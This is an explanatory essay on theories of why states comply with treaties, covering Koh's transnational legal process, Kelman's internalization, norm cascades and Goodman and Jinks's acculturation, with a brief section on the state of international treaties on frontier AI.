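# Norm internalization and transnational legal process as a theory of treaty compliance, and its use for AI

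## What does it mean for a state to internalize a rule?

In the study of international law, norm internalization is the process by which an outside rule becomes part of a country's own law, routines or values, so that its officials follow it without weighing each time whether to comply. A norm here is a shared standard of what a given kind of actor ought to do. Since the 1990s, some lawyers and political scientists have used internalization to explain why governments keep treaties. The best-known legal version of this explanation is called transnational legal process.

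The idea of internalization addresses an old puzzle about why governments keep treaties. No world police force enforces them, and governments seldom punish one another for breach. Chayes and Chayes (1993) pointed out in *On Compliance* that sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. Yet most governments appear to keep most of their treaties most of the time. The international lawyer Louis Henkin made that claim in almost those words, and other scholars have repeated it since. Simmons, a political scientist who reviewed the research in 1998, wrote that even some leading realists, who explain world politics by power, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

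Nobody has measured how often states keep their treaties, and Chayes and Chayes doubted that anybody could. They asked how one should count Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. It is a plausible working assumption that states mostly keep their treaties, and so is the rival claim that they keep them only when doing so serves their interests.

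### Punishment, help or habit

Enforcement theory holds that states comply with demanding treaties only when other states would punish a breach. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrated the logic with two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and agree to cut it. The deeper the agreed cut, the more each country can gain by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. The prospect that the other side will stop cooperating for a while deters cheating. In the example, a threat of two periods without cooperation supports a 5 percent cut, while even a threat to end cooperation forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on assumptions such as how much governments value the future, but in general deeper agreements need heavier punishments. On this view, a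 good record of compliance may mean only that most treaties require little.

Chayes and Chayes's managerial theory starts from the observation that many breaches are not calculated. A treaty's wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the economy may change in ways beyond anyone's control. The remedy is to talk, settle the disputed meaning, send technical or financial help and make each party's conduct visible to the others. Chayes and Chayes also gave reasons why a government would comply by default. Reopening a decision takes time that officials need for more urgent matters. Bureaucracies run on rules, so an official who proposes an outright violation has to make a strong case for it. Treaty negotiations also often last for years, during which a government may revise its idea of its interests.

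Internalization theorists start from habit and revised interests. In their account, officials, legislators, courts, firms and campaigners argue over a rule, interpret it and build it into domestic law and routine, until breaking it is no longer an ordinary option. Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, complained that rational choice theorists leave this out and treat every act of obedience as a new calculation. He compared this to a driver working out on each trip, as if for the first time, whether to fasten the seat belt or stop at a red light.

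### Koh's four relations between a rule and conduct

Koh, a Yale law professor who became the US State Department's senior human rights official soon after he gave this lecture, explained his terms with an example from a sabbatical in England, where everybody drove on the left and the law required it. He distinguished four possible relations between the rule and the behavior. The first is coincidence, which could hardly explain the behavior of millions of drivers. The second is conformity, in which people know the rule and follow it when convenient, but don't feel bound by it when it is inconvenient. Koh gave the imagined example of a few Scots drifting to the right in empty parts of the Hebrides. Compliance is a stronger relation, in which people accept the rule for external reasons, such as getting an insurance benefit or avoiding a traffic ticket or a collision. In the strongest relation,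 obedience, they have made the rule part of their own values.

Koh's speeding example shows the difference between complying with a rule and obeying it. A driver going 100 miles an hour who brakes to 60 at the sight of a police car is complying with the speed limit, while one who keeps to the limit when nobody is watching is obeying it. The difference is harder to see in driving on the left, because self-interest alone would keep nearly everyone on the correct side. Similarly, a government that keeps a treaty it has no wish to break reveals very little about its reasons.

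Koh accepted that pressure helps produce obedience. He argued that Americans began to wear seat belts for several reasons at once: the police gave out tickets, people worked out that belts prevented injury, the rule gained legitimacy, the authorities ran slogans, and federal standards changed how manufacturers built cars. His own children, who grew up with these influences, regarded wearing a seat belt as part of being a law-abiding person. Coercion and internalization can thus both contribute to compliance with the same rule. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to test, since several causes usually affect the same conduct.

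The distinction draws on older work in social psychology. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, separated three processes by which one person accepts influence from another, and Kelman (2006) restated them in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*. In compliance, a person goes along to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and the new behavior tends to appear only under surveillance. In identification, the person wants to maintain a relationship that is part of their self-image, so the behavior lasts while that relationship is in mind. In internalization, the behavior fits the person's own values, so it appears whenever those values are relevant, whether or not anyone is watching, although competing values can still override it.

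Kelman tested this on Black college freshmen, who heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control rewards and penalties, another seemed attractive, a third seemed expert and trustworthy, and the fourth seemed none of these. The students then filled in one questionnaire under the speaker's surveillance, one when only reminded of the speaker, and one with neither surveillance nor a reminder. Agreement with the powerful speaker depended on surveillance, and agreement with the attractive speaker depended on having that speaker in mind. Agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither.

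An earlier experiment by Kelman suggests a possible drawback of strong incentives. He gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that went against their views and asked them to write essays. Pupils who were offered an assured reward for agreeing wrote more essays in agreement, but their attitudes changed less than those of pupils with a freer choice. If governments behaved the same way, a heavy threat or a large payment would make them comply with a rule but do little to make them believe in it. That is a doubtful assumption, because Kelman studied individuals who had heard a single message. His results are more useful as a vocabulary for studying treaties than as evidence about them.

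### How a norm spreads among states

A state can internalize a rule only if its interests can change. Constructivists in international relations hold that interaction with others partly shapes a state's interests and identity. Rational choice theorists generally treat interests as fixed before states interact, and see law as a way to change incentives. Koh sided with the constructivists, and his leading example was South Africa, which moved from outlaw status to a constitutional order with international human rights norms in its domestic law. The case shows that a state's identity can change, but the change came with many years of outside coercion and a domestic political transformation, so the separate effect of legal argument is hard to isolate.

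Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) is constructivism's standard account of how such change happens. They treat norms and rationality as compatible, since campaigners often plan strategically how to change what other people want. They divide the development of a successful norm into three stages, each with its own actors and motives.

| Stage | Who drives it | Why they act | How the norm spreads |
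|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs: private people or groups who campaign for a norm and recruit officials to it | Empathy, altruism, belief in the ideal | They persuade a first group of states |
| Cascade | The early states, international organizations, networks of campaigners | States want legitimacy, membership of the group and esteem | Praise, censure and monitoring, with material sanctions and incentives behind them |
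| Internalization | Professions and bureaucracies | Little deliberate choice remains | Professional training, repetition, habit |

Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from the evidence that norms rarely reach the tipping point between emergence and cascade before about a third of all states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls meeting of 1848 to 1930, to spread to twenty states, then spread to some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. The causes also changed. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but afterwards countries did so without any.

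The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 had accepted the Ottawa treaty that December. Which states join also matters. Britain and France both produced mines, so their support for the ban in mid-1997 carried more weight than that of a country with none to give up. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out.

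The scheme is better at describing norms that succeeded than at predicting which ones will. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms reach a tipping point or could predict where and when they would. Many norms never reach that point. The temperance movement shared many of its organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it failed to reach a critical mass.

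### Where in a state a rule can take hold

A state is made up of many people. Chayes and Chayes listed the bodies that normally took part in preparing an American position on arms control: the national security staff, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and sometimes others. People within each body also disagree. Saying that a state has internalized a rule is therefore shorthand that can mean at least four different things.

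Internalization can refer to what officials believe. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec, whom Chayes and Chayes quote, recalled that early meetings under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it, and that many of them would have found a violation personally embarrassing. Evidence of such beliefs can be found in what officials argue in private, in memoranda and minutes that no foreign government will see. This kind of internalization can be lost when the officials who hold the beliefs leave office.

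Standing procedures last longer. The signs of internalization here are that staff carry out a legal review or write a report without being specially ordered to, and that anyone who wants to depart from the rule has to justify it. An official may follow such a procedure for a whole career without having an opinion on the treaty behind it.

A statute is the easiest form of internalization to observe because its text is public. Koh pointed to American statutes that adopted international norms on genocide, war crimes, torture and religious freedom. But a statute can go unused, so a better sign of internalization is a court or agency that applies it against its own government.

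Public expectation is the most diffuse of the four. It shows when the press, the opposition or voters treat a breach as a scandal and ministers feel obliged to answer. Finnemore and Sikkink linked this to a government's standing at home, since citizens judge their leaders partly by what other countries say about those leaders.

Officials can recognize a norm without having internalized it. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that when American officials explained why they had to keep land mines in South Korea, they showed that they recognized a norm against such weapons, since otherwise they would have had nothing to explain. But they had plainly not internalized it. Officials who have fully absorbed a norm tend not to discuss breaching it, because the idea doesn't occur to them. This is difficult to distinguish from cases where nobody discusses a breach because nobody is tempted by one. The most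 informative cases are therefore those in which a breach would bring a clear gain and little outside penalty, and some officials propose it. Even then, a researcher needs evidence of the norm that is separate from the conduct it is supposed to explain, or the argument is circular.

### Is there an AI treaty to internalize?

As of October 2026, no binding treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, appears to exist. The closest is a convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization. Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, but it is about keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it is not yet in force. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*,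 2026). *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in Overheid.nl's Dutch treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime.

When the European Union ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through its AI Act. It had adopted the Act in June 2024, three months before the convention opened for signature, so the Act cannot count as an example of a treaty changing domestic law. Finnemore and Sikkink noted that many international norms start out as domestic ones, and the norms in the Act may be among them. The evidence on frontier AI concerns voluntary norms and domestic law, so it bears on treaty compliance only by analogy.

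## How does an international rule enter a country's own law and habits?

In Koh's theory of transnational legal process, rules move between domestic and international law in both directions. Koh (2006) writes in *Why Transnational Law Matters* that a country "downloads" a rule when it takes international law into its own law, as most countries have done with the ban on forced disappearance. Countries can also "upload" a domestic rule into international law. Western legal systems uploaded the right to a fair trial into the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and nearly every country then downloaded it.

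His fullest example is the law merchant, a body of commercial custom that Mediterranean traders developed. English merchants brought it home, and it passed into English law and then into American common law. Forty-nine states later wrote it into statute through the Uniform Commercial Code, and in 1988 it became treaty law for the United States through a United Nations convention on the sale of goods. However, traders on all sides gain from common rules, so we can learn little from the example about rules that a government would like to break.

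### The cycle of interaction, interpretation and internalization

The process begins with what Koh calls interaction, in which one actor draws another into a dispute before a body that can declare what the law is. The actor may be a campaign group, a refugee's lawyer or another government, and the body may be a court, a treaty organization or a legislature. The dispute leads to an interpretation, a statement of what the general rule requires in that case. The actor who started the dispute then tries to make that interpretation part of the other side's legal system. If this internalization succeeds, the other side comes to see the rule as its own obligation and obeys it.

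Interpretation matters because general rules leave many questions open. A ban on returning refugees to their persecutors doesn't settle whether it covers people picked up at sea, so a government can endorse the ban while denying that it applies to them. After a ruling on that point, the government can no longer leave the question vague.

One round seldom changes much, but Koh argues that repeated rounds change what a government wants and how it sees itself, partly because organizations build the rules into their routines. Ministries assign their lawyers to check policy against international rules, and agencies write standard procedures, much as companies did when the law began to require them to deal with sexual harassment and workplace safety. Later decisions build on these procedures, and officials who depart from them meet resistance. In time, decision-makers also try to avoid appearing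 to act unlawfully at home.

The other part is constructivist. Koh regards national interests and identities as products of culture, ideology, learning and knowledge, so taking part in legal argument can change them. Countries such as Chile, Argentina and Poland had moved between dictatorship and democracy, and he asked whether obeying international law might itself help make a state law-abiding.

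The claim about organizations is much easier to check than the claim about identity. A historian can find a procedure, date it and see whether officials followed it when they would have preferred not to, while a change of identity leaves no comparable record.

### Who carries the rule

Koh contrasted this process with what he called the horizontal story of enforcement, in which governments and intergovernmental bodies press other governments to comply. He thought this story was largely one of failure for human rights, because the rules were mostly declarations and the bodies monitoring them had almost no power to enforce them. But he considered the horizontal story incomplete rather than wrong. If Canada wants Japan to join the land-mine treaty, the two governments will talk. In what Koh calls the vertical story, campaigners, private citizens and international organizations also argue with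 officials about why Japan should join, and a rule that governments made among themselves gradually becomes part of domestic law.

The vertical story involves more actors. Norm entrepreneurs, the private campaigners in Finnemore and Sikkink's first stage, often start it. Koh's examples range from William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, to the Dalai Lama. They recruit governmental norm sponsors, who use their official positions to promote the norm, as Jimmy Carter did for human rights. Transnational issue networks form around them, made up of officials, academics, foundations and activists who work on the same problem in several countries.

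These people then need a forum that can declare the rule. Koh calls these law-declaring fora. They include courts, treaty bodies, legislatures and even private organizations, and together they form an interpretive community that tests what the norm means. He lists the UN General Assembly, the Security Council, the International Court of Justice, a war crimes tribunal, the US Congress and an American appeals court among the bodies that had interpreted the ban on genocide as it applied to the war in Bosnia. Inside the government, the process continues through bureaucratic compliance procedures, in which legal advisers such as those in the US State Department play a large part.

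Issue linkage, the last item on Koh's list, means that a rule adopted for one subject binds a government in another, so it isn't an agent in the ordinary sense. His example is some of the best evidence in the lecture. In 1988 a presidential proclamation extended American territorial waters from three miles to twelve. In May 1992 the United States began to intercept fleeing Haitians on the high seas and return them summarily, while those who reached territorial waters were entitled to proceedings in the United States. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida, inside the new limit, and began planning to send its passengers back. After a senior Justice Department official learned of a 1988 opinion by the department's own lawyers, the Coast Guard consulted the State and Justice Departments and brought the boat ashore.

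The officials had already started to do the opposite, so it is hard to argue that they were only doing what they wanted anyway. But Koh was not a neutral observer, because he and his students were suing the government over its Haitian policy. And the rule that stopped the Coast Guard came from an American proclamation, so the episode is better evidence that domestic rules bind officials than that international rules do.

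### Social, political and legal internalization

Koh distinguished three ways a country can internalize a norm. Social internalization occurs when a norm gains so much public legitimacy that people generally follow it. Political internalization occurs when the political elite accepts the norm and argues for it as government policy. Legal internalization occurs when executive, legislative or judicial action makes the norm part of the domestic legal system.

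The executive route needs only a decision by a president or an agency, so a later president can often undo it. In the legislative route, parliament writes the norm into a statute or the constitution, and officials must obey it as domestic law even if their government would rather not. Britain took this route slowly. Clement Attlee's government ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in the early 1950s, and judges brought parts of it into British law over the following decades. When Koh spoke in 1998, a Labour government was about to put it into an act of Parliament.

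Courts can bring international rules into domestic law when they decide lawsuits. Under a rule from an 1804 case about a ship called the Charming Betsy, American judges read ambiguous statutes so that they don't conflict with international law. In 1980 a federal appeals court went further and let Paraguayan victims sue a Paraguayan official for torture under an obscure eighteenth-century statute. Other courts followed, and in the early 1990s supporters of what became the Torture Victim Protection Act cited those rulings as precedents. Koh credits the work on that act with helping to persuade skeptical officials to accept ratification of the UN Convention against Torture.

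Courts, legislatures and the public don't always adopt a rule in the same order. The United States led the drafting of the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not make it part of its domestic law until November 1988, long after the public had accepted the norm. In the torture cases, the courts acted first.

Courts can also block an international rule from taking hold in domestic law. In the Haitian case, Koh and his students argued that both the Refugee Convention and an American statute forbade the government to return refugees from the high seas. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, so the government could legally continue. Even so, international bodies condemned the policy, the Congressional Black Caucus and other African-American groups pressed for a safe haven, and in the fall of 1994 the government changed course and intervened in Haiti. Koh counts this as movement toward compliance,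 but it reflects domestic politics at least as much, and the legal reading he had opposed was still the law.

Success in court also depends on who the judges are. By 2006 Koh saw the Supreme Court as divided between justices who thought courts should help bring international law into American law and justices who wanted to leave that to Congress and the president. He expected Justice Kennedy's vote to decide many of these cases.

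### Land mines, from a meeting in Washington to American policy

Koh's account of the land-mine campaign covers most of the stages. At the end of 1991, activists met in Washington and decided to create the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They won over a governmental sponsor, Senator Patrick Leahy. In 1992 Congress passed his measure to stop American exports of land mines for one year, and President Bush signed it. Pope John Paul II, Princess Diana and the International Committee of the Red Cross also supported the campaign.

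The campaigners made little progress toward a total ban in United Nations talks. Together with sympathetic governments, they set up a new forum, the Ottawa process, and found another sponsor in Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister. The process was the main interaction, and it produced a clear statement of the norm in the Ottawa treaty, which banned the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

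Internalization in the United States came largely through the president and his agencies. The United States at first declined to sign the landmine convention, but Koh credits the new regime with leading it to stop selling mines, develop better technology for finding and clearing them, and spend at least $100 million a year on such programs. It also pledged to stop using anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea by 2003 and to sign the convention by 2006. Koh thought the government might obey the convention within a decade by absorbing its norms into everyday practice.

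The United States had not signed the convention by the end of 2006. Its early steps required fairly little sacrifice. It gave up exports and paid for clearance, but kept the mines in Korea, where its officials believed they needed them. An enforcement theorist would have expected the same pattern. The stages also came out of order, since Leahy's export ban preceded the convention by five years. This order is largely consistent with Koh's theory, which allows for uploading, but it makes it harder to tell what the convention itself added.

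### Five explanations at once

Koh meant his theory to complement existing explanations of why nations obey international law. He grouped those explanations under five headings and argued that all five work together, using the seat belt as his model.

| Explanation | Why states follow rules | Seat-belt counterpart | Koh's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stronger states make them | Police hand out tickets | It leaves room for compliance but none for obedience |
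| Self-interest | Cooperation pays in the long run | People avoid injury and gain insurance benefits | It neglects how rules enter domestic law |
| Legitimacy or liberal identity | Fair rules attract compliance, and democracies prefer to deal through law | Wearing a belt becomes part of being law-abiding | Peer pressure may do the work, and even Libya kept the rules on letters of credit |
| Community | Members of a society of states share its values | Authorities repeat "Seatbelts Save Lives" | It neglects how rules enter domestic law |
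| Legal process | Argument and interpretation turn rules into domestic law and habit | State laws and federal standards build the belt into driving | The state-to-state version is incomplete |

He drew practical advice from the scheme. If the United States wanted China to respect human rights, it should apply sanctions, offer trade benefits, encourage Hong Kong's liberal legal identity to spread to Beijing, press China to ratify the main covenant on civil and political rights, and draw Chinese citizens' groups into international exchanges. Trying all five is sensible policy because nobody knows which will work, but it would be useless as a test of the theory. If China changed, researchers couldn't separate the effects of the five measures, and if it didn't, a defender of the theory could say that one of them had been too weak.

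The same difficulty affects the theory as a whole. Koh conceded that the process works sporadically and that its failures, such as Rwanda and Cambodia, are often easier to see than its successes. He gave no way to predict which to expect. He also wrote that a single deviation tends to draw a country into a cycle of violations, and that the resulting friction may push it back toward compliance. The theory would therefore fit both a country that keeps violating a rule and one that returns to it. In *Transnational Legal Process*, an article on how the theory developed, Jefferies writes that one of the theory's main limitations is that it doesn't sufficiently describe the actors and processes of internalization.

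Koh also treated the theory as a guide to action. In later work quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2012), he advised people who want to embed human rights principles in law to trigger the process themselves. Advocates choose cases they hope to win, and several of his examples are cases that he or his allies fought, so a fair test of the theory would need cases that someone else had chosen.

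Some of the theory's narrower claims could be tested and found false. Koh argued that how much a state takes part in the legal process matters more than whether it is liberal, disagreeing with scholars who expected democracies to comply better with international law. Researchers could test this by measuring both and comparing them. The theory also implies that an internalized rule should outlast the pressure that led to its adoption. If governments regularly dropped such rules as soon as sanctions ended or a new party took office, the idea of obedience would explain little.

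### Keohane and the rationalist reply

Robert Keohane's *When Does International Law Come Home?* (1998) was one of several responses to Koh's *The 1998 Frankel Lecture*, which set out how nations "domesticate" international law. Koh cites the article as the leading example of a more sophisticated kind of rational choice theory. This approach divides the state into its parts instead of treating it as a single calculating actor. It also includes international institutions and cross-border groups, and allows for long-term interests and repeated interaction. In this view, international rules matter at home because they change what domestic groups and agencies stand to gain or lose. For instance, an exporter who profits from a trade agreement will lobby to keep it, and so will a ministry that has built its work around it.

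A rationalist can therefore accept much of Koh's mechanism without his idea of obedience. A rule can become part of domestic law and gain organizations that defend it without anyone's values changing. The two positions are closer than Koh's criticism suggests. He cited an earlier paper by Keohane when describing how domestic decision-making becomes "enmeshed" with an international commitment. He also concluded that nations come to obey out of "a perceived self-interest that becomes institutional habit", which rationalists such as Keohane could easily accept.

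Koh replied that even the subtler rationalist analysis remains thin because it misses how legal argument creates new options and changes what the actors want. Deciding between the two accounts would require a case in which officials kept following a rule after the domestic groups that had benefited from it lost their stake in it. Neither the Haitian boats example nor the land mines example is such a case.

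Koh also conceded that rationalist theories worked best in trade and arms control, where governments are still the main players, and less well in human rights, debt restructuring and commercial transactions, where there are many private actors. An arms control case such as the 1985–1987 dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is therefore a harder test of his theory than a human rights case. A treaty on frontier AI would fall somewhere between, because private companies build the systems while governments have security reasons to care about them.

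### A hostile president, and Hakimi's objection

In a 2018 book, Koh applied the theory to the first term of Donald Trump, who openly dismissed international law, covering issues from immigration to climate change and North Korea's nuclear weapons. In *Why Should We Care About International Law?*, a review of the book, Hakimi (2020) identifies two main claims. The first is that international law constrained American foreign policy even under Trump, because absorbed rules had become defaults that take sustained effort to change. The second is that Trump could have pursued long-standing American goals more effectively by using international law than by ignoring it.

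A president who rejects a rule is a good test of the theory, because his own beliefs can't explain why his government still follows it. But Koh published the book in the second year of the term. Lawsuits take years, and formally leaving a treaty may too. After so short a time, it is hard to tell whether a government will keep following a rule or is slowly abandoning it.

The book was also a call to resist. *The Assumptions of Koh's Transnational Legal Process as Counter-Strategy* (Martin, 2018), which closed an online symposium on Koh's article of the same name as the book, summarized the strategy: people inside and outside government should work to make international law "stickier", so as to "enmesh and exhaust the rogue regime". Martin saw in the symposium's essays a potential paradox in the theory and a weakness in its use as a counter-strategy. One plain weakness is that a treaty's opponents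 can use the same process. A hostile administration has its own lawyers, agencies and court cases, and can use them to fix a narrow reading of the treaty in domestic law, much as the government did in the Haitian case.

Opinio Juris' *Trump vs. International Law* (2018), a favorable review, quotes Koh's answer to defeats in court, which is that whatever the outcome, "such litigation serves a critical signaling and public education function". He may well be right that lawsuits are useful for campaigning. But if lost lawsuits count in the theory's favor along with won ones, we can't use lawsuits to test it.

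Hakimi objected to the way Koh valued international law. She didn't dispute that it can change what governments do, though she found some of his claims overdrawn. But because he defended international law for the outcomes it prescribes, he had to show that those outcomes are good, and in her view he didn't. For example, he credited international law with a system to end war. Yet a government could obey all the rules and still fight many wars, because they permit military operations with the Security Council's authorization, with the consent of the state where they take place, or on a justifiable claim of self-defense.

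Hakimi thought much of the law's value lay in providing a shared method of arguing about public power. People in different countries can use it to discuss what is happening, why, and whether anyone should respond, and she thought this practice was deteriorating under Trump. Koh's theory partly accommodates this idea. He had criticized the rationalists for overlooking law as a communal way of making decisions, and Hakimi granted that the law's more diffuse effects on behavior were arguably implicit in his account. But his cases lead up to a change in policy, such as a boat brought ashore or a halt to mine exports. If Hakimi is right, breaches matter too, as does whether a government that breaks a rule still gives legal reasons that other countries can contest.

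## Do states change because they are persuaded, pressed by peers or forced?

Koh's theory combines power, self-interest, argument and habit, so it can't show which of them changed a government's conduct. In *How to Influence States* (2004), the American law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks tried to separate the causes. They distinguished three ways that states and institutions influence other states: coercion, persuasion and acculturation. They complained that legal scholars concentrated on coercion and persuasion, even though structural obstacles limit both in human rights law.

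### Belief, public conduct and cost

Suppose a government lets outside inspectors into its prisons for the first time. Its ministers may have concluded that inspection prevents torture, which is persuasion. They may have noticed that every government they regard as a peer already allows it, which is acculturation. Or a lender may have made inspection a condition of a loan, which is coercion. All three lead to the same initial result, but their effects differ later.

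Persuasion changes what officials believe. Advocates persuade partly by framing, which means connecting a new rule to something officials already accept, and partly by giving them information and reasons they had not considered. We would expect persuaded officials to give the same reasons in a private memorandum as in a public speech and, as in Kelman's account of internalization, to apply the rule even when nobody is watching.

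Acculturation changes public conduct first. Goodman and Jinks define it as the process by which actors adopt the beliefs and behavior of the surrounding culture without actively weighing the merits or the material gains and losses. Governments imitate states they identify with, seek status among them and try to avoid shame. In *International Law and State Socialization* (2005), a reply to their critics, Goodman and Jinks added that the pressure is both social and cognitive, because people dislike losing standing and dislike the discomfort of being out of step with others. This pressure grows with the size of the reference group, its importance to the actor and the actor's exposure to it. One would therefore expect governments to adopt a rule when their peers do, whether or not it suits their circumstances, and officials to talk in private about embarrassment and about which states they are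 grouped with.

Coercion uses material threats and rewards to change what a state gains or loses from an action, without changing its beliefs. Goodman and Jinks later renamed it material inducement in *Socializing States* (2013), which is a better label because the mechanism includes payments. Coerced conduct should be best where inspectors look and should deteriorate when the threats or payments stop.

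### Why copied rules often stay on paper

Goodman and Jinks describe acculturation as incomplete internalization because it often produces public conformity without private acceptance. The usual sign of this is decoupling, which means formally adopting a rule without following it in practice. For example, governments ratify human rights treaties and write liberal constitutions while their police behave much as before. This happens because other states can observe a ratification more easily than police conduct, so a government conforms where it is observed and follows its own preferences elsewhere. AI companies that copy one another's safety policies could behave in the same way.

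In *Do States Socialize?* (2005), the international lawyer José Alvarez questioned whether acculturation produces anything beyond cosmetic reform. Koh, in his own response, called it a middle way between coercion and persuasion. Goodman and Jinks replied that acculturation is a process, and that the decoupling of formal rules from practice is only one possible result. Even if no one has argued for a rule, a government can absorb it completely because it takes for granted that modern states have such rules.

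They also gave three reasons why shallow adoption may bring a state's practice closer to the norm. First, a ratification or a new constitutional right gives domestic groups a legal claim and some legitimacy, which they can use even if the government never meant to honor the commitment. Second, publicly endorsing a norm creates expectations, and officials who keep professing something they don't believe may come to believe it, an effect that the social theorist Jon Elster calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Third, other governments learn that a signature proves little, so a state that once gained credit just by ratifying may later have to pass a statute, and later still show a good record.

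The third reason holds only if other governments check what a state does after signing and care what they find. Otherwise, the state will keep getting full credit for its signature. Goodman and Jinks said these changes need the right conditions, and thought another twenty to forty years might be a reasonable time to build a durable human rights culture. Two of their examples, women's suffrage and decolonization, spread rapidly at times.

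The statistical evidence for the optimistic view is mixed. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005) compared government repression across countries from 1976 to 1999. It found that governments often ratified treaties for show and that their practices sometimes got worse afterwards, but that practices improved where a country had stronger links to international civil society. Goodman and Jinks cited the study, with reservations about how it measured abuses. Its findings support the first of the three reasons, that outsiders and citizens can use an empty promise, better than they support the idea that a promise changes the government that made it. Goodman and Jinks's *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law* (2008) returned to the most worrying possibility, that acculturation makes non-compliance permanent by giving governments an accepted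 way to look compliant.

### Who may join, how exact the rules are, and who checks

A treaty's drafters need to know which mechanism they are relying on, because different mechanisms require different treaty designs. Goodman and Jinks examined three design choices: whether to set conditions for membership, how precise to make the obligations, and how to enforce them. They argued that the three mechanisms imply conflicting choices, and most of the conflict follows from the mechanisms' definitions.

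| Design choice | If coercion does the work | If persuasion does the work | If acculturation does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Governments that first meet set conditions, so that entry is a reward | Governments whose officials will listen, in groups small enough for real discussion | As many governments as possible, so that staying out looks odd |
| How precise the rules are | Exact limits, so that members agree when a penalty is due | Principles with reasons attached, which members refine as they argue | A simple, recognizable model that others can copy |
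| How breaches are monitored and answered | Inspection, followed by loss of a benefit | Expert review and confidential discussion | Public comparison with respected peers, with praise and shaming |

Some of these measures work against each other. Officials will be less candid with an inspector looking for grounds for a penalty than with an expert who has come to discuss a problem. If a public report shows that nearly every member is in breach, enforcers gain useful information, but each government also learns that its peers break the rule.

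The conflict is clearest over membership. Suppose a government with a bad record on torture wants to join a human rights treaty. If states change because they are forced, the existing members should keep it out until it reforms, because they have the most leverage while it still wants to join. This works only if membership is valuable. The European Union could demand a great deal of applicants because it offered markets and money, but members of a treaty that offers little more than obligations have little to withhold.

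A drafter relying on persuasion would admit a government that doesn't yet accept the rule early, so that its officials attend the meetings where they might be persuaded. But if the treaty admits many such governments at once, their officials may persuade one another that the rule is unreasonable. Acculturation also favors open membership, because each new member enlarges the reference group and comes under its influence. But if any government can join, membership may lose its value as a mark of respectability, and governments would then have less reason to care about their standing in the group.

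Kelley's *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004) compared persuasion with membership incentives in four applicants to European institutions: Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia. It examined whether their governments changed policies on ethnic minorities when international officials merely urged them to, and when the officials also made membership depend on it. Conditions on membership produced most of the changes. Urging alone seldom worked against strong domestic opposition, although it often shaped the policy that a government eventually adopted. The finding supports conditional membership where the reward is large, but it is much weaker evidence about treaties that can't offer such a reward.

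### Institutional copying around the world

Much of the evidence for acculturation comes from sociologists who study what they call the world polity, a shared global culture that supplies models of what a proper state should have. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli, Thomas and Ramirez (1997) imagined explorers discovering an unknown society on an island, and expected that it would soon have a government like other states', with the usual ministries, schools and statistics, whatever the island needed.

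Researchers have looked for the same mismatch between form and need in real cases. Finnemore's *International Organizations as Teachers of Norms* (1993) traced how governments set up offices to direct national science policy, mostly between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s. Countries with very different levels of wealth, research spending and scientific staff set up similar offices at about the same time, after UNESCO had begun to promote them. If they had been responding to a need to manage their scientists, we would have expected each country to act once it reached a certain level of research. In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), a study of 133 countries between 1890 and 1990, Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan documented the shift that Finnemore and Sikkink described in what drove women's suffrage, from domestic pressure to a worldwide trend.

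Simple coercion explains these patterns poorly. Goodman and Jinks pointed out that powerful states often adopt human rights law late, and that norms unwelcome to them, such as decolonization, spread in much the same way as norms that suited them. But the studies infer states' motives from patterns of adoption. In Finnemore's case, an international organization taught governments what to do, which looks partly like persuasion. Goodman and Jinks accepted that the global evidence "says little about how this process works", and that only the individuals who act for states are socialized, not the states themselves.

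### Officials in Britain, China and Brussels

Records of what officials told each other are better evidence of motives. Goodman and Jinks used the legal historian Brian Simpson's *Britain and the Genocide Convention* (2002), which draws on British government files. The British government at first saw no need for a convention, because genocide was already an international crime and a poorly supported treaty might weaken the ban. By June 1948 a Home Office minute described this position as "dangerously near unsupportable". That December the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, urged the foreign secretary to vote for the text, warning that Britain would otherwise be in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa and would face criticism at home and in the General Assembly. Britain voted in favor.

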